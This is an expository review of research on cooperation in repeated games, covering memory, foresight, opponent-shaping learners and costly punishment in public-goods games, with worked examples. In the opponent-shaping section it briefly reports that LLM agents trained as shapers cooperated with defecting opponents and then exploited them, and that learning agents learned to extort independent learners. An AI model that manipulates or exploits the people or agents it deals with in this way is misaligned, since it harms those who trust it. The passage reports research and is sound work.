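They conclude that long memory helps mainly in small groups. This may well be right, but the simulations test it only weakly, because other things changed along with group size. With r fixed, the marginal return fell from 0.6 in pairs to 0.12 in the group of ten. The group of ten was also the entire population, so withholding a contribution lowered everyone else's payoff by the same amount. Selection responds only to differences in payoff, so retaliation couldn't put a free-rider at a disadvantage. Ten-player groups drawn from a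 population of thousands would be a fairer comparison. The calculations that isolate the effect of memory length cover only pairs.

#### Remembering what the other player did

Results for two players are more exact. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a donation game in which a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b. Each player counts how often the partner defected in the last n rounds (n here is the length of memory, not the size of the group). To sustain full cooperation, a player must always cooperate with a partner who has not defected in those rounds, and must lower her probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each defection she remembers.

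If the benefit of cooperation to the partner, b, is twice its cost, c, a player who remembers one round can cooperate at most half the time after a defection. One who remembers two rounds can cooperate 75% of the time after one defection and 50% after two. With a memory of n rounds, each defection lowers the player's probability of cooperating by c/(nb) in each of the next n rounds. The partner therefore loses n × c/(nb) × b = c on average, exactly what she saved by defecting. A longer memory spreads the same amount of retaliation over more rounds.

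In evolutionary simulations with memories of one to three rounds, longer memory increased cooperation. The increase was much smaller when players could only count defections than when they could also respond to the order of the defections. Players who evolved with two rounds of memory reacted more strongly to a defection in the most recent round than to one in the round before.

#### Remembering how well a strategy paid

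Players also use memory when they decide whom to copy, and cooperation falls if they judge by their last payoff alone. Glynatsi and colleagues found that this reduced cooperation from 52% to 37% when b was three times c, and by more when b was ten times c. In both cases, remembering two or three payoffs was enough to restore most of the lost cooperation.

In their analysis, a single payoff misleads people because a defector whose partner happens to cooperate in the last round earns b, more than a cooperator's b − c, and so looks worth copying. Raising b doesn't help, because b is always more than b − c. If selection is strong, cooperators can persist only if defectors usually earn nothing in the last round, which means forgiving fewer than half of all defections. Learners who know the average payoffs can see that defection does poorly overall, so cooperators among them can forgive more when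 b is high.

*Knowing the past improves cooperation in the future* (Danku, Perc and Szolnoki, 2019) found a similar benefit for players who interact in pairs with their neighbours and whose only strategies are to always cooperate or always defect. In one prisoner's dilemma, defectors took over when a payoff lost half its weight with each step into the past, and cooperators took over when it lost a tenth. Someone who has just started to exploit her neighbours has a high current payoff but not yet a high average, so defection spreads more slowly.

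#### People with long and short records

In the models, more memory usually helps cooperation and at worst does nothing, but this may not be true of people. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, had 368 students play 150 rounds of a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each student played each round with a random, anonymous member of their group of eight. Before choosing, they saw what both players had done in the pair's last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings. Since they couldn't recognise each other, this record was the only history they could use.

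Cooperation started at about 50%. Without a record it fell to about 10%, and with any record it eventually rose above 50%. It was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past meetings, and significantly lower when they saw four.

Ma and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Students were less likely to betray a partner who had always cooperated if the record was longer. But defections influenced them more than cooperation did, and a longer record kept defections visible for longer. In the model they fitted to the results, a typical conditional cooperator who sees a record with no defections cooperates 91% of the time if it covers two meetings and 99% if it covers four. If half of the recorded actions are defections, the figures are 80% and 76%.

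The jump in cooperation from no record to a record of one meeting is the most convincing result. The decline after two meetings is less certain. A record of two meetings did significantly better than both no record and a record of four, but Ma and colleagues don't report that it did better than a record of one or three, and four meetings is still a short history. They also fitted their model's two parameters to the cooperation rates the model is meant to explain. Still, a full record can clearly make it harder to recover from a period of low cooperation, and the title *The Memory Curse* suggests a similar worry about language models.

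#### Can one round be enough?

In August 2026, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reported that evolution can produce nearly full cooperation among players with very little memory. Nowak simulated pairs playing a wide range of games. In populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, players who remembered one round reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, they could do so even when a cooperator gave up 99.7% as much as the partner gained, given a large enough population and suitable selection strength. In populations of 100, many of the same dilemmas had poor outcomes.

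Cooperation breaks down when reciprocators gradually become too lenient by chance and defectors then spread. This drift is slower in a large population with frequent mutation, because many different reciprocal strategies exist side by side.

Players needed a second round of memory in many snowdrift games, where the best reply is to do the opposite of what the partner does. In most of these games two players do best by taking turns. Players with one round of memory often got stuck in long stretches where the same person did all the cooperating, while those with two rounds learned to alternate. Two rounds were also needed in prisoner's dilemmas when Nowak allowed only strategies that are almost certain to cooperate or almost certain to defect in each situation. A player with one round of memory seems to need the option of sometimes forgiving a defection.

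These results depend on conditions that favour cooperation. In most of the simulations, players made a mistake only once in 10,000 decisions, and new strategies tended to have probabilities close to 0 or 1. When Nowak instead drew the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, far fewer games reached the maximum. All the games were also between two players, so retaliation always affected the intended player.

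## What does looking ahead add?

A player with foresight cares about later payoffs and forecasts how others will respond to her, and each is useless without the other. She has to forecast both what the others will do and what they would do if she acted differently. Several well-known models of reasoning leave out the second forecast, and Perry and Gavrilets compare these models with foresight in a game small enough to solve by hand.

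### A leader who looks one round ahead

A subordinate can produce a good worth b at a cost of c to himself. A leader receives a share θ of the good and the subordinate keeps the rest. The leader can inspect at a cost of h, and if she catches the subordinate shirking, she pays a further k to fine him d. With b = 4, θ = 0.5, c = 3, d = 2 and h = k = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Leader inspects | Leader doesn't inspect |
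|---|---|---|
| Subordinate produces | Subordinate −1, leader 1.5 | Subordinate −1, leader 2 |
| Subordinate shirks | Subordinate −2, leader −1 | Both 0 |

The subordinate does best to produce if the leader inspects and to shirk if she doesn't. The leader saves money by not inspecting, whatever the subordinate does. So in the only equilibrium of a single round, she doesn't inspect and he shirks.

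Now suppose that the leader puts weight ω on her forecast payoff in the next round and 1 − ω on her payoff in this one. She expects the subordinate to produce in the next round if she inspects now, and to shirk if she doesn't. Inspecting therefore brings her θb in the next round. If he is already producing, it costs her only h, and she gains by inspecting when

ωθb > (1 − ω)h, which means ω > h/(θb + h)

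If he is shirking, she also has to pay for the fine, so the condition becomes

ωθb > (1 − ω)(h + k), which means ω > (h + k)/(θb + h + k)

In the example, the two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.33.

- Below 0.2, the leader never inspects and the subordinate never produces.
- Between 0.2 and 0.33, she keeps inspecting a subordinate who already produces, but won't start inspecting one who shirks. Both situations are equilibria.
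- Above 0.33, she inspects in either case, and he produces.

This doesn't take much patience. A leader who values the next round half as much as the present one has an ω of 0.33.

Between the thresholds, the outcome can also depend on how large a change the leader considers. At ω = 0.25, a leader who changes her inspection rate in small steps ends up always inspecting if she starts above one third and never inspecting if she starts below it. But if she considers switching straight to constant inspection, she will do so from any starting point, because the subordinate will then produce and she will have no fines to pay for.

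#### Why other ways of thinking fail

A leader who considers only her payoff in the current round never inspects, because inspecting always lowers it. More sophisticated reasoning about the subordinate doesn't change this. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. From level 1 up, the leader's best reply to whatever she predicts the subordinate will do is not to inspect. A level-1 subordinate may produce if he thinks a random leader inspects often enough, but a level-2 subordinate realises that she won't inspect.

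In fictitious play, players estimate from past rounds how often the other player takes each action, and choose the best reply. The leader again finds that she saves money by not inspecting, and the subordinate soon notices. Perry and Gavrilets also tried a form of reinforcement learning, in which players become more likely to repeat actions that brought high payoffs, but it failed too. The leader pays for an inspection immediately but benefits a round later, when the benefit may reinforce a different action.

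Selective imitation can succeed without foresight. Suppose leaders copy other leaders who earn more, and each subordinate responds to what his own leader did in the previous round. A leader who always inspects earns 1.5 per round and one who never inspects earns nothing, so inspection spreads. This works because leaders compare payoffs after the subordinates have responded. When subordinates also imitated, at the same speed as the leaders, inspection and production both died out. Perry and Gavrilets report that in earlier models where both sides imitate, enforcement could evolve if leaders changed strategies much more slowly than subordinates. As in the repeated public-goods game, selection can replace foresight only if strategies last long enough for their consequences to affect payoffs.

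The leadership game differs from a public-goods dilemma because the subordinate loses 1 per round when he produces and would be better off if nobody did anything. Foresight gives the leader a reason to coerce him, which is different from helping a group reach an outcome that all its members prefer.

#### From one subordinate to a group

Perry, Shrestha and colleagues (2018) had earlier simulated whole groups in *Collective Action Problem in Heterogeneous Groups with Punishment and Foresight*. Members could contribute and punish free-riders, and the groups faced challenges from nature or competed with their neighbours. With limited foresight, members contributed and also took on the burden of punishing, which each would otherwise have left to the others. More powerful members specialised in punishment, while weaker ones mostly contributed.

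Foresight increased cooperation but did not necessarily raise payoffs. In the leadership game, for example, if an inspection costs 1.2 instead of 0.5, a leader with an ω above 0.375 will still keep inspecting a subordinate who produces. She earns 0.8 per round and he loses 1, so their combined payoff would be higher if he stopped producing. A rise in contributions is therefore weak evidence that a group is better off, especially if some members can make others contribute.

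### Limited horizons

Foresight can also support cooperation without fines if players believe that their contributions encourage others. Huberman and Glance's *Diversity and Collective Action* models agents who expect the game to last about H more rounds. Each agent believes that contributing leads others to contribute and that free-riding leads others to free-ride. The agents expect this influence to be stronger when more of the group contributes and weaker when the group is larger.

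From these beliefs, Huberman and Glance derive a form of conditional cooperation. If agents reconsider their choice about once per round, they contribute when the share of the group that contributed is above

(n − r) / (H(r − 1))

The share can't be more than 1, so a group can sustain cooperation only if it has fewer than about H(r − 1) + r members. With r = 2.5 and H = 50, the limit is 77. In groups of up to 10, cooperation is the only stable outcome, because one contributor is enough to get the rest to contribute. Between these sizes, the outcome depends on how many contribute at the start. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, agents need a horizon of more than four rounds, which corresponds to a δ above 0.75, while the grim trigger needs only 0.5.

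The size limit comes mainly from the agents' beliefs about influence. A horizon of 50 rounds corresponds to a δ of 0.98, and at r = 2.5 the grim trigger could sustain cooperation at that δ in a group of any size, provided that everyone noticed every defection. Huberman and Glance assume that one person has less influence in a larger group. This is reasonable, but they don't derive it, and nothing in the model makes the agents' beliefs accurate.

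Their simulations also show that cooperation can last a long time in a group too large to sustain it indefinitely. Two cooperating groups of six, with a horizon of 9.5 rounds and r = 2.5, merged into a group of twelve. Agents failed to do what they intended 7% of the time. Cooperation lasted about 5,000 steps on average, then collapsed suddenly when enough mistakes coincided. Someone who watched only the first thousand steps could easily have concluded that cooperation was secure. With an error rate of 9%, the collapse typically came within hundreds of steps. Cooperation also collapsed sooner when agents differed in how many contributors they needed to see, lasting about 1,300 steps on average.

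Larger groups can cooperate more when their members differ in patience. Haag and Lagunoff let players choose how much to cooperate, so an impatient player can cooperate partially. In a pair with one patient and one impatient member, the patient one faces only an impatient partner. If the group doubles and keeps the same mix, she faces one patient and two impatient partners, so she has more reason to cooperate, while the impatient members have less. Haag and Lagunoff show that, under fairly weak conditions, the first effect is larger and average cooperation rises.

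#### Correct forecasts over a short horizon

Philippe Jehiel's *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (1998) takes a stricter approach. It describes an equilibrium in which each player chooses what is best over a limited number of coming moves and forecasts those moves correctly, even in situations that never arise.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome, permanent defection, is an equilibrium for players with unlimited foresight, however patient they are. Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, finds that limited foresight rules out permanent defection and can lead players to cooperate throughout. In this model, a player's estimate of future payoffs also depends on a randomly changing state of mind, so a short horizon alone may not be enough to produce this result. The result is for the prisoner's dilemma and doesn't show whether limited foresight would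 also prevent permanent free-riding in a group.

Seeing further can also harm cooperation, because players may defect once they see the end of the game coming. *Three steps ahead* studies a prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, in which players differ in how early they learn when it will end. Someone who finds out three rounds before the end can start defecting earlier than someone who finds out one round before. If players sometimes, but not always, observe how far ahead their opponent can see, the two types can coexist in an evolutionarily stable population, meaning one that rare newcomers with other strategies can't invade. Players in this population cooperate early in the game. This partly answers whether foresight would evolve in the first place, which Perry and Gavrilets leave open, although here the players foresee the end of the game rather than each other's responses.

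### When the resource reacts instead of the players

In the linear game, foresight is useless if nobody responds to contributions. It becomes useful if free-riding damages a resource that everyone will need later. A player then has to forecast what will happen to the resource, but doesn't need to expect anything of the other players.

Suppose that in the four-player game, each free-rider adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a shared resource collapses at the end of the round. After a collapse, every player loses 3 in each later round, whatever anyone does. A player still gains 0.6 immediately by free-riding, and no player responds to another's choices.

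If the other three always contribute, our player earns 0.6 per round by contributing too. A collapse would leave her 3.6 worse off in every later round, and free-riding once raises the chance of this by 0.1. Contributing is therefore at least as good if

0.1 × 3.6 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.6, which means δ ≥ 0.625

If the others always free-ride, the resource will probably collapse soon anyway, and her contribution can only delay the collapse. In this case, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 0.91.

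| Weight on the next round (δ) | Best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.625 | Free-ride, whatever the others do | Dilemma |
| 0.625 to 0.91 | Contribute if enough others do | Coordination problem |
| Above 0.91 | Contribute, whatever the others do | No conflict between self-interest and the group |

The players' preferences and the state of the resource are enough to produce these results, without any record of who contributed. If a single missed contribution made collapse certain, and players earned nothing afterwards, the first threshold would be 0.5, the same as with the grim trigger. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, the title of a 2020 paper by Barfuss and colleagues on collective action under risk of collapse, sums up the change.

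The size and timing of the damage matter as much as patience. If each free-rider added only 1 percentage point to the risk, the first threshold would rise to about 0.94. Players might also fail to notice a slow change in the resource, or disagree about its cause.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. In the example above, the players survive the collapse and suffer its consequences, so a worse collapse gives them more reason to contribute. But if the group might not survive, later payoffs count for less. Suppose the whole group also has a 5% chance of perishing in each round for unrelated reasons. A player whose δ was 0.95 now has a δ of about 0.90, and no longer contributes when all the others free-ride.

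In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) study a more detailed case, the InvestESG simulation, in which five companies and three investors face climate risk over 100 years. Companies can spend part of their capital to reduce the risk, which depends on what all of them have spent so far. With the simulation's original settings, even investors who cared almost entirely about environmental and social scores made little difference to the outcome.

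To find out why, Duque and colleagues varied how effective the spending was. A company alone in the market, which received all the benefit of its spending, began to spend much more when each dollar was about 30 times as effective as in the original. At 70 times, the full simulation became a dilemma. Similarly, in the public-goods game, r must be high enough for contributions to benefit the group before the group's interests can conflict with those of its members. A model of a depletable resource can therefore fail to produce cooperation simply because cooperation isn't worthwhile.

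### Agents that learn about each other's learning

Learning agents adjust their behaviour by trial and error, usually to earn as much as possible over a whole game. They can therefore take later payoffs into account and still lack the second part of foresight. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings and changes its behaviour in ways that would raise its own payoff if the others did not change theirs.

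In the linear game this leads to free-riding, since contributing less always raises a player's own payoff if the others don't change their contributions. Learners that can respond to the previous round could in principle discover reciprocity, but at the start their responses are mostly random and give nobody much reason to cooperate. They tend to learn to defect before they learn to reciprocate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) adds that each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too, while standard methods assume it stays the same.

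Opponent shaping tries to solve this problem by having an agent consider how its behaviour will affect what the others learn. The first such method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), appeared in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates the other player's next learning step and uses it to choose its own. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as thinking one step ahead.

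Shaping still depends on reciprocity. If a LOLA agent in the linear game could only choose a fixed probability of contributing, it could not teach the others to contribute, because each of them would lose 0.6 by contributing no matter what the agent did. It has to make its contributions depend on theirs, so that they learn that contributing raises their own payoffs.

LOLA also needs the other player's payoffs and learning rule, and its calculation is wrong if the other player is shaping too. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, does not calculate the other player's next step. It plays many games against a learner and finds from experience which behaviour earns the highest payoff in the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that M-FOS, with no prior knowledge of the strategy, rediscovered one that people had found at most a decade earlier.

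#### From extortion to cooperation

Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily make an agent more cooperative. Its most profitable strategy against an independent learner is often extortion, in which it mostly defects but rewards the learner's cooperation just enough to keep the learner cooperating. Weis and colleagues build on work by Meulemans and colleagues, who argued that cooperation appears when two extorters meet. Each makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate a little more, and neither faces an opponent that will cooperate for a smaller reward.

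Weis and colleagues tested this in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Their agents saw the whole history of the current game. They played half their games against other learning agents and half against players with randomly chosen fixed strategies. They weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. The agents ended up cooperating with each other, but they defected if they trained only against each other or were told their opponent's identity at the start.

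Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. An agent that trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and respond most profitably. A second agent, training against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative. The results support the explanation well, but they also show that cooperation depends on the mix of opponents during training.

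Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use a computer to discover the learning rule itself. Their agent, DUOS, sees only its own payoffs and the moves in each game. It plays 50 matches of 20 rounds against the same opponent and changes its strategy after each match.

| Opponent of DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma | How often DUOS cooperates by the end | How often the opponent cooperates by the end |
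|---|---|---|
| An independent learner | 16.4% | 92.9% |
| A copy of DUOS | 99.8% | 99.8% |

To check that DUOS was influencing what the independent learner learned, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match. The learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so the high figure in the table depends on DUOS changing its behaviour as the learner changes.

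When Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against itself, they credited both copies with their average payoff. This removes much of the conflict between the copies, so their cooperation is less impressive than it looks. The agents of Weis and colleagues are better evidence that selfish learners can reach cooperation, because each maximised its own payoff. Language models can also exploit independent learners, as DUOS did. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that models trained as shapers cooperated for longer with opponents who initially defected, and then exploited them.

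#### More than two players

Souly and colleagues extended shaping to groups of three to five. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives each of the others 2, which makes it a linear public-goods game with a marginal return of two thirds. A single shaper exploited its co-players in every three-player game but had mixed success in larger groups. The gain in total group payoff over independent learning also shrank as groups grew.

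Li and Hao's condition for one player to be able to enforce cooperation, r > n/2, holds here at every group size, so the payoffs alone don't explain the difficulty. It more likely lies in the learning. Suppose the shaper contributes only after rounds in which all the learners did, and the learners start by contributing at random half the time. In a group of three, a learner's contribution determines whether the shaper contributes next only if the other learner also contributes. This happens half the time, so the contribution brings back 1 on average, exactly what it cost. In a group of five, three other learners must also contribute, which happens one time in eight, so the average return is 0.25. Learners in the larger group stop contributing long before they could discover that full cooperation pays.

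Adding shapers doesn't always help. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the total fell. In games that required a majority to cooperate, two shapers coordinated in groups of three but failed in larger ones. Souly and colleagues trained the shapers in each group together, so shapers that had never met might do worse.

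Duque and colleagues had more success with the eight agents in their investment simulation, using a method called Advantage Alignment. The method builds a kind of reciprocity into the learning rule. An agent treats an action's benefit to others as a reason for taking it if the agent's own recent results have been better than expected, and as a reason against it if they have been worse. The agents ended with more total wealth than independent learners, including those with an added incentive to care about the environment. However, Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because it didn't pass their reproduction tests, so it may not work as well in other games.

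The largest groups of cooperating learners could impose fines. In *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning*, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2008) gave each agent an estimate of how its actions, including fines, would change what the others learned. These agents kept cooperating in groups of more than 250, and only a lack of computer memory prevented larger tests. Short-sighted learners did poorly in the same game because imposing a fine immediately lowers the punisher's own payoff and brings no immediate benefit.

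## When does punishment stabilise cooperation, and who bears its cost?

A fine makes free-riding less profitable without anyone having to withhold a contribution. In the linear game a free-rider gains c(1 − r/n), so a selfish player contributes if

total deduction she expects > c(1 − r/n)

The total includes the fines from all her groupmates, and a fine imposed only half the time has to be twice as large to have the same effect. The condition does not depend on δ or on earlier rounds, so fines can secure contributions in a single round among strangers, where retaliation has no effect, if someone is willing to pay to impose them.

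In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, she ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. She would have had 32 if she had contributed everything too, so she gains 12 by withholding. Each token that a groupmate spends on punishing her removes three of hers. Four tokens spent on punishment therefore cancel her gain, and a fifth leaves her worse off than if she had contributed.

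The fines have to be larger if players copy whoever does best in their group, because they then compare the free-rider's 44 tokens with the contributors' 24.

| Tokens spent on punishing the free-rider | What she has left | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | Free-riding gains her 12 |
| 4 | 32 | She earns the same as if she had contributed |
| 5 | 29 | She would have done better to contribute |
| 7 | 23 | She has less than a contributor who didn't punish |
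| 11 | 11 | She has less than a contributor who paid for all the fines alone |

Players could spend at most ten tokens on any one groupmate, so someone who punished alone could at best draw level with the free-rider.

Punishment also costs the group tokens, but only when someone carries it out. If members spend five tokens to punish a free-rider, she loses 15, so the group loses 20 in total. It gains 12 tokens in each later round in which she contributes everything, so it needs two such rounds to come out ahead.

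Punishment works only if someone is willing to carry it out. Lohse and Waichman (2020) point out in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* that people who care only about their own money won't pay to punish if they get nothing back, now or later. A free-rider who knows this has no reason to fear a fine. Among selfish players who meet only once, the option to punish therefore has no effect on cooperation.

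### People punish even when they gain nothing by it

In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, 240 students played six rounds with the option to punish and six without it. No two students met more than once, so a punisher could not profit from a free-rider's later contributions, yet 84% of the students punished somebody at least once. In the last round with the option to punish, 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while 76% contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders. In their earlier experiment, they had found that people punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard.

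Lohse and Waichman tested whether people would also punish on behalf of others. They arranged participants in a sequence of three-person groups, called generations. Each member of the first group received €10. If the group gave up at least €15 in total, each member of the next group received €10 and the group faced the same choice. Otherwise the game ended and all later groups got nothing. Contributors got nothing back, and free-riders did not reduce their groupmates' earnings.

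In some sessions, group members could pay to reduce each other's earnings by up to €6, which is more than the €5 someone saved by not paying an equal share. The second group received its money in 56% of these sessions, compared with 29% of the sessions without punishment. The fourth and last group received its money in 17% of sessions with punishment and 0% of those without. Punishment therefore helped even though the punishers had lost nothing to the free-riders, but most sequences still broke down before the end. There were only 35 sessions, so the percentages for the later groups are very uncertain.

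### Does the group end up better off?

Punishment helps a group little if the gain from higher contributions is spent on fines. In 2008 Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the long game. Gächter's explanation, reported in National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, is that once the threat of punishment has united a group, its members punish less and less while the gains from cooperating keep growing. Cooperation weakened at the very end, when some players risked contributing less and others punished with impunity.

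A much larger experiment shows that whether punishment helps depends on more than the length of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and the price of fines. They compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment, using data from 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions.

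In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money. But efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything and nobody pays for fines. The extra contributions should have raised efficiency by about 0.07, so punishment must have cost the groups roughly 0.15, about twice what it brought in. In the second wave, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of statistical significance.

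The effect of punishment varies widely around these averages. For the second wave, Alsobay and colleagues chose 20 settings at random and ran each one 8 to 12 times. In the worst setting, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40, and in the best it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81. The true range is probably narrower, because they estimate that only 37% of the variation between settings reflects real differences rather than chance. Their players also contributed an unusually large amount without punishment, which left less room for fines to help.

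The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could talk to each other. It also mattered whether their money started in their own account or in the pool, whether they could contribute part of it, how many rounds they played, whether they saw each other's earnings and whether they could give rewards. Many of these features interact. For example, how much a longer game improves the results of punishment depends on whether players can talk, so the 2008 result is a poor guide to long games in general.

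#### Stronger fines and unreliable information

More powerful fines don't reliably make up for the cost of punishment. In one laboratory game, each unit spent on punishing took 50 units from the target. Players contributed almost everything and rarely punished, but they still earned less than they would have without punishment. At that rate, a few unnecessary fines can cancel the gains from many rounds of cooperation.

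Ambrus and Greiner found that the right strength of punishment depends on how well players can see each other's contributions. When players saw contributions perfectly, more severe punishment raised both contributions and earnings. The standard form of punishment lowered earnings when players saw contributions imperfectly, even in a long game. Very severe punishment then brought earnings back to about the level without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only just offset the fines.

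Suppose that in the four-player game with 20 tokens, one contribution in ten looks like free-riding, and the group spends five tokens on punishing each apparent offender. In a fully cooperative group this destroys 8 tokens per round on average, out of a total gain from cooperation of 48. The loss continues because new mistakes keep occurring, but most of the gain remains. Poor visibility would therefore make punishment harmful overall only if it also changed how people behave. *The cost of noise* reports that it does. Under noisy conditions, players punished the worst free-riders less often, and their average spending on punishing people who had contributed more than they had rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units.

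### Punishing contributors and striking back

Antisocial punishment is the punishment of people who contribute more than the punisher. It weakens deterrence because a player compares the fines she can expect for free-riding with those for contributing. In the 20-token game, the difference must be more than 12 tokens to deter free-riding. If contributors lose 6 tokens to antisocial fines, free-riders must lose more than 18.

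In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared punishment in 16 cities, using the ten-round game that CORE Econ describes. Participants in every city punished free-riders, but antisocial punishment varied widely. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston, and were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment.

Comparing cities can't establish that antisocial punishment destroyed cooperation in some of them. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* cautions that such findings are only correlational. When its experimenters varied how many people cooperated in a two-player game, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across cities. The paper suggests that antisocial punishment may still keep contributions low in some places, though distrust or weak norms could also produce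 both the punishment and the low contributions.

Raihani and Bshary cite a meta-analysis of 18 societies, which found that punishment increased cooperation more in wealthier societies with high trust. It also found signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results, so the average benefit reported in the literature is probably too high.

The effect of punishment also depends on the type of public good. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common, and confirmed that it harmed cooperation in the linear game. They then made the group's outcome depend on its lowest contribution. Players punished less in this version, but punishment raised contributions substantially and left the groups better off. In the linear game, contributions are useful even if one member gives nothing, so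 a group can more easily tolerate a free-rider.

#### Revenge

Raihani and Bshary note that most experiments that find a benefit from punishment prevent targets from retaliating, for instance by reshuffling the groups after each round. If a contributor spends five tokens on a fine and the free-rider spends five on counter-punishment, the contributor loses 20 in total. Even if the free-rider then contributes everything, the contributor gains 8 per round and needs three rounds to recover.

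Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players could retaliate against those who had punished them. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups without punishment, even though free-riding was common in the latter.

Players who can talk to each other contribute and earn more than those who can't, whether or not counter-punishment is possible. Fines may be easier to accept if the group has already agreed on what everyone should contribute, and the group may need fewer of them.

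### Why punishers disappear

Even if fines work perfectly, players who pay for them earn less than players who contribute but leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. We can study its effect in an evolving population using the earlier four-player game with c = 1 and r = 1.6. Each punisher contributes and spends 0.1 to fine each free-rider in the group 0.3. Plain contributors never punish. Groups form at random from a large population, and players copy those with higher average payoffs.

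1. If everyone is a punisher, a newcomer who free-rides gains 0.6 but loses 0.9 in fines, so free-riding can't spread.
2. A newcomer who contributes without punishing earns exactly as much as a punisher while nobody free-rides. If a share y of the population free-rides, she meets 3y free-riders on average and saves 0.3y by not fining them.
3. Contributors can therefore replace punishers by chance when there are no free-riders, and imitation favours them whenever there are some.
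4. Once punishers make up less than two thirds of the population, the average fine is below 0.6 and free-riding pays.
5. Free-riders spread, and the remaining punishers have more people to fine. They fall behind faster, until everyone free-rides.

A lone punisher can't reverse this. In a group with three free-riders, she loses 0.6 by contributing and another 0.3 by punishing.

Contributors who fail to punish could themselves be punished, but this is also costly, so players again have an incentive to leave it to others. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, add that when nobody free-rides, nobody has an occasion to punish, so punishers are hard to tell apart from contributors who never would. They conclude that a few free-riders can help to preserve cooperation by revealing who is willing to punish.

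#### Tying punishment to contribution

A model can rule out second-order free-riding by assumption, as Battu (2021), *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, does. Each of its 100 agents contributes only if it sees enough others contribute, and agents with lower thresholds both contribute and punish more readily. Cooperation evolves if fines are large enough. But because one trait controls both decisions, an agent can't become a reliable contributor who never punishes.

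Battu justifies the link with experiments in which contributors do most of the punishing. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* argues that this pattern may be misleading, because someone may contribute only to avoid a fine, or free-ride only because they expect others to. As the paper's title indicates, people disposed to free-ride do not leave the punishing to others. The cost of punishment therefore doesn't fall only on the most cooperative members of a group, and people can be willing to punish without being willing to contribute.

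### Four ways to keep punishment going

Other models let players contribute without punishing and add something that keeps punishers in the population anyway.

#### Competition between groups

Boyd and colleagues proposed in 2003 that groups with punishers survive because they outcompete other groups. Competition between groups can't easily sustain plain contributors, who earn 0.6 less than free-riders in the example however rare free-riders become. Punishers earn only 0.3y less than contributors, where y is the share of free-riding, so their disadvantage almost vanishes when free-riding is rare. If people free-ride by mistake in 1% of cases, punishers earn 0.003 less, which is one two-hundredth of the contributors' disadvantage. Even weak competition between groups can make up for such a small difference.

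This argument assumes that cooperative groups regularly replace uncooperative ones, that migration and imitation across groups don't erase the differences between them, and that punishers are already common. Battu objects that models of this kind explain why punishment lasts once it is common within a group, but not how it became common.

#### The option to stay out

In 2007, Hauert and colleagues added punishers to the game in which loners can stay out for a fixed income. When nearly everyone stays out, either plain contributors or punishers can spread. If plain contributors spread, the cycle continues as it does without punishers. If punishers spread, free-riders can't spread until chance has replaced many of the punishers with plain contributors, so the population spends much longer in the cooperative state. When everyone has to take part, the population gets stuck in universal free-riding.

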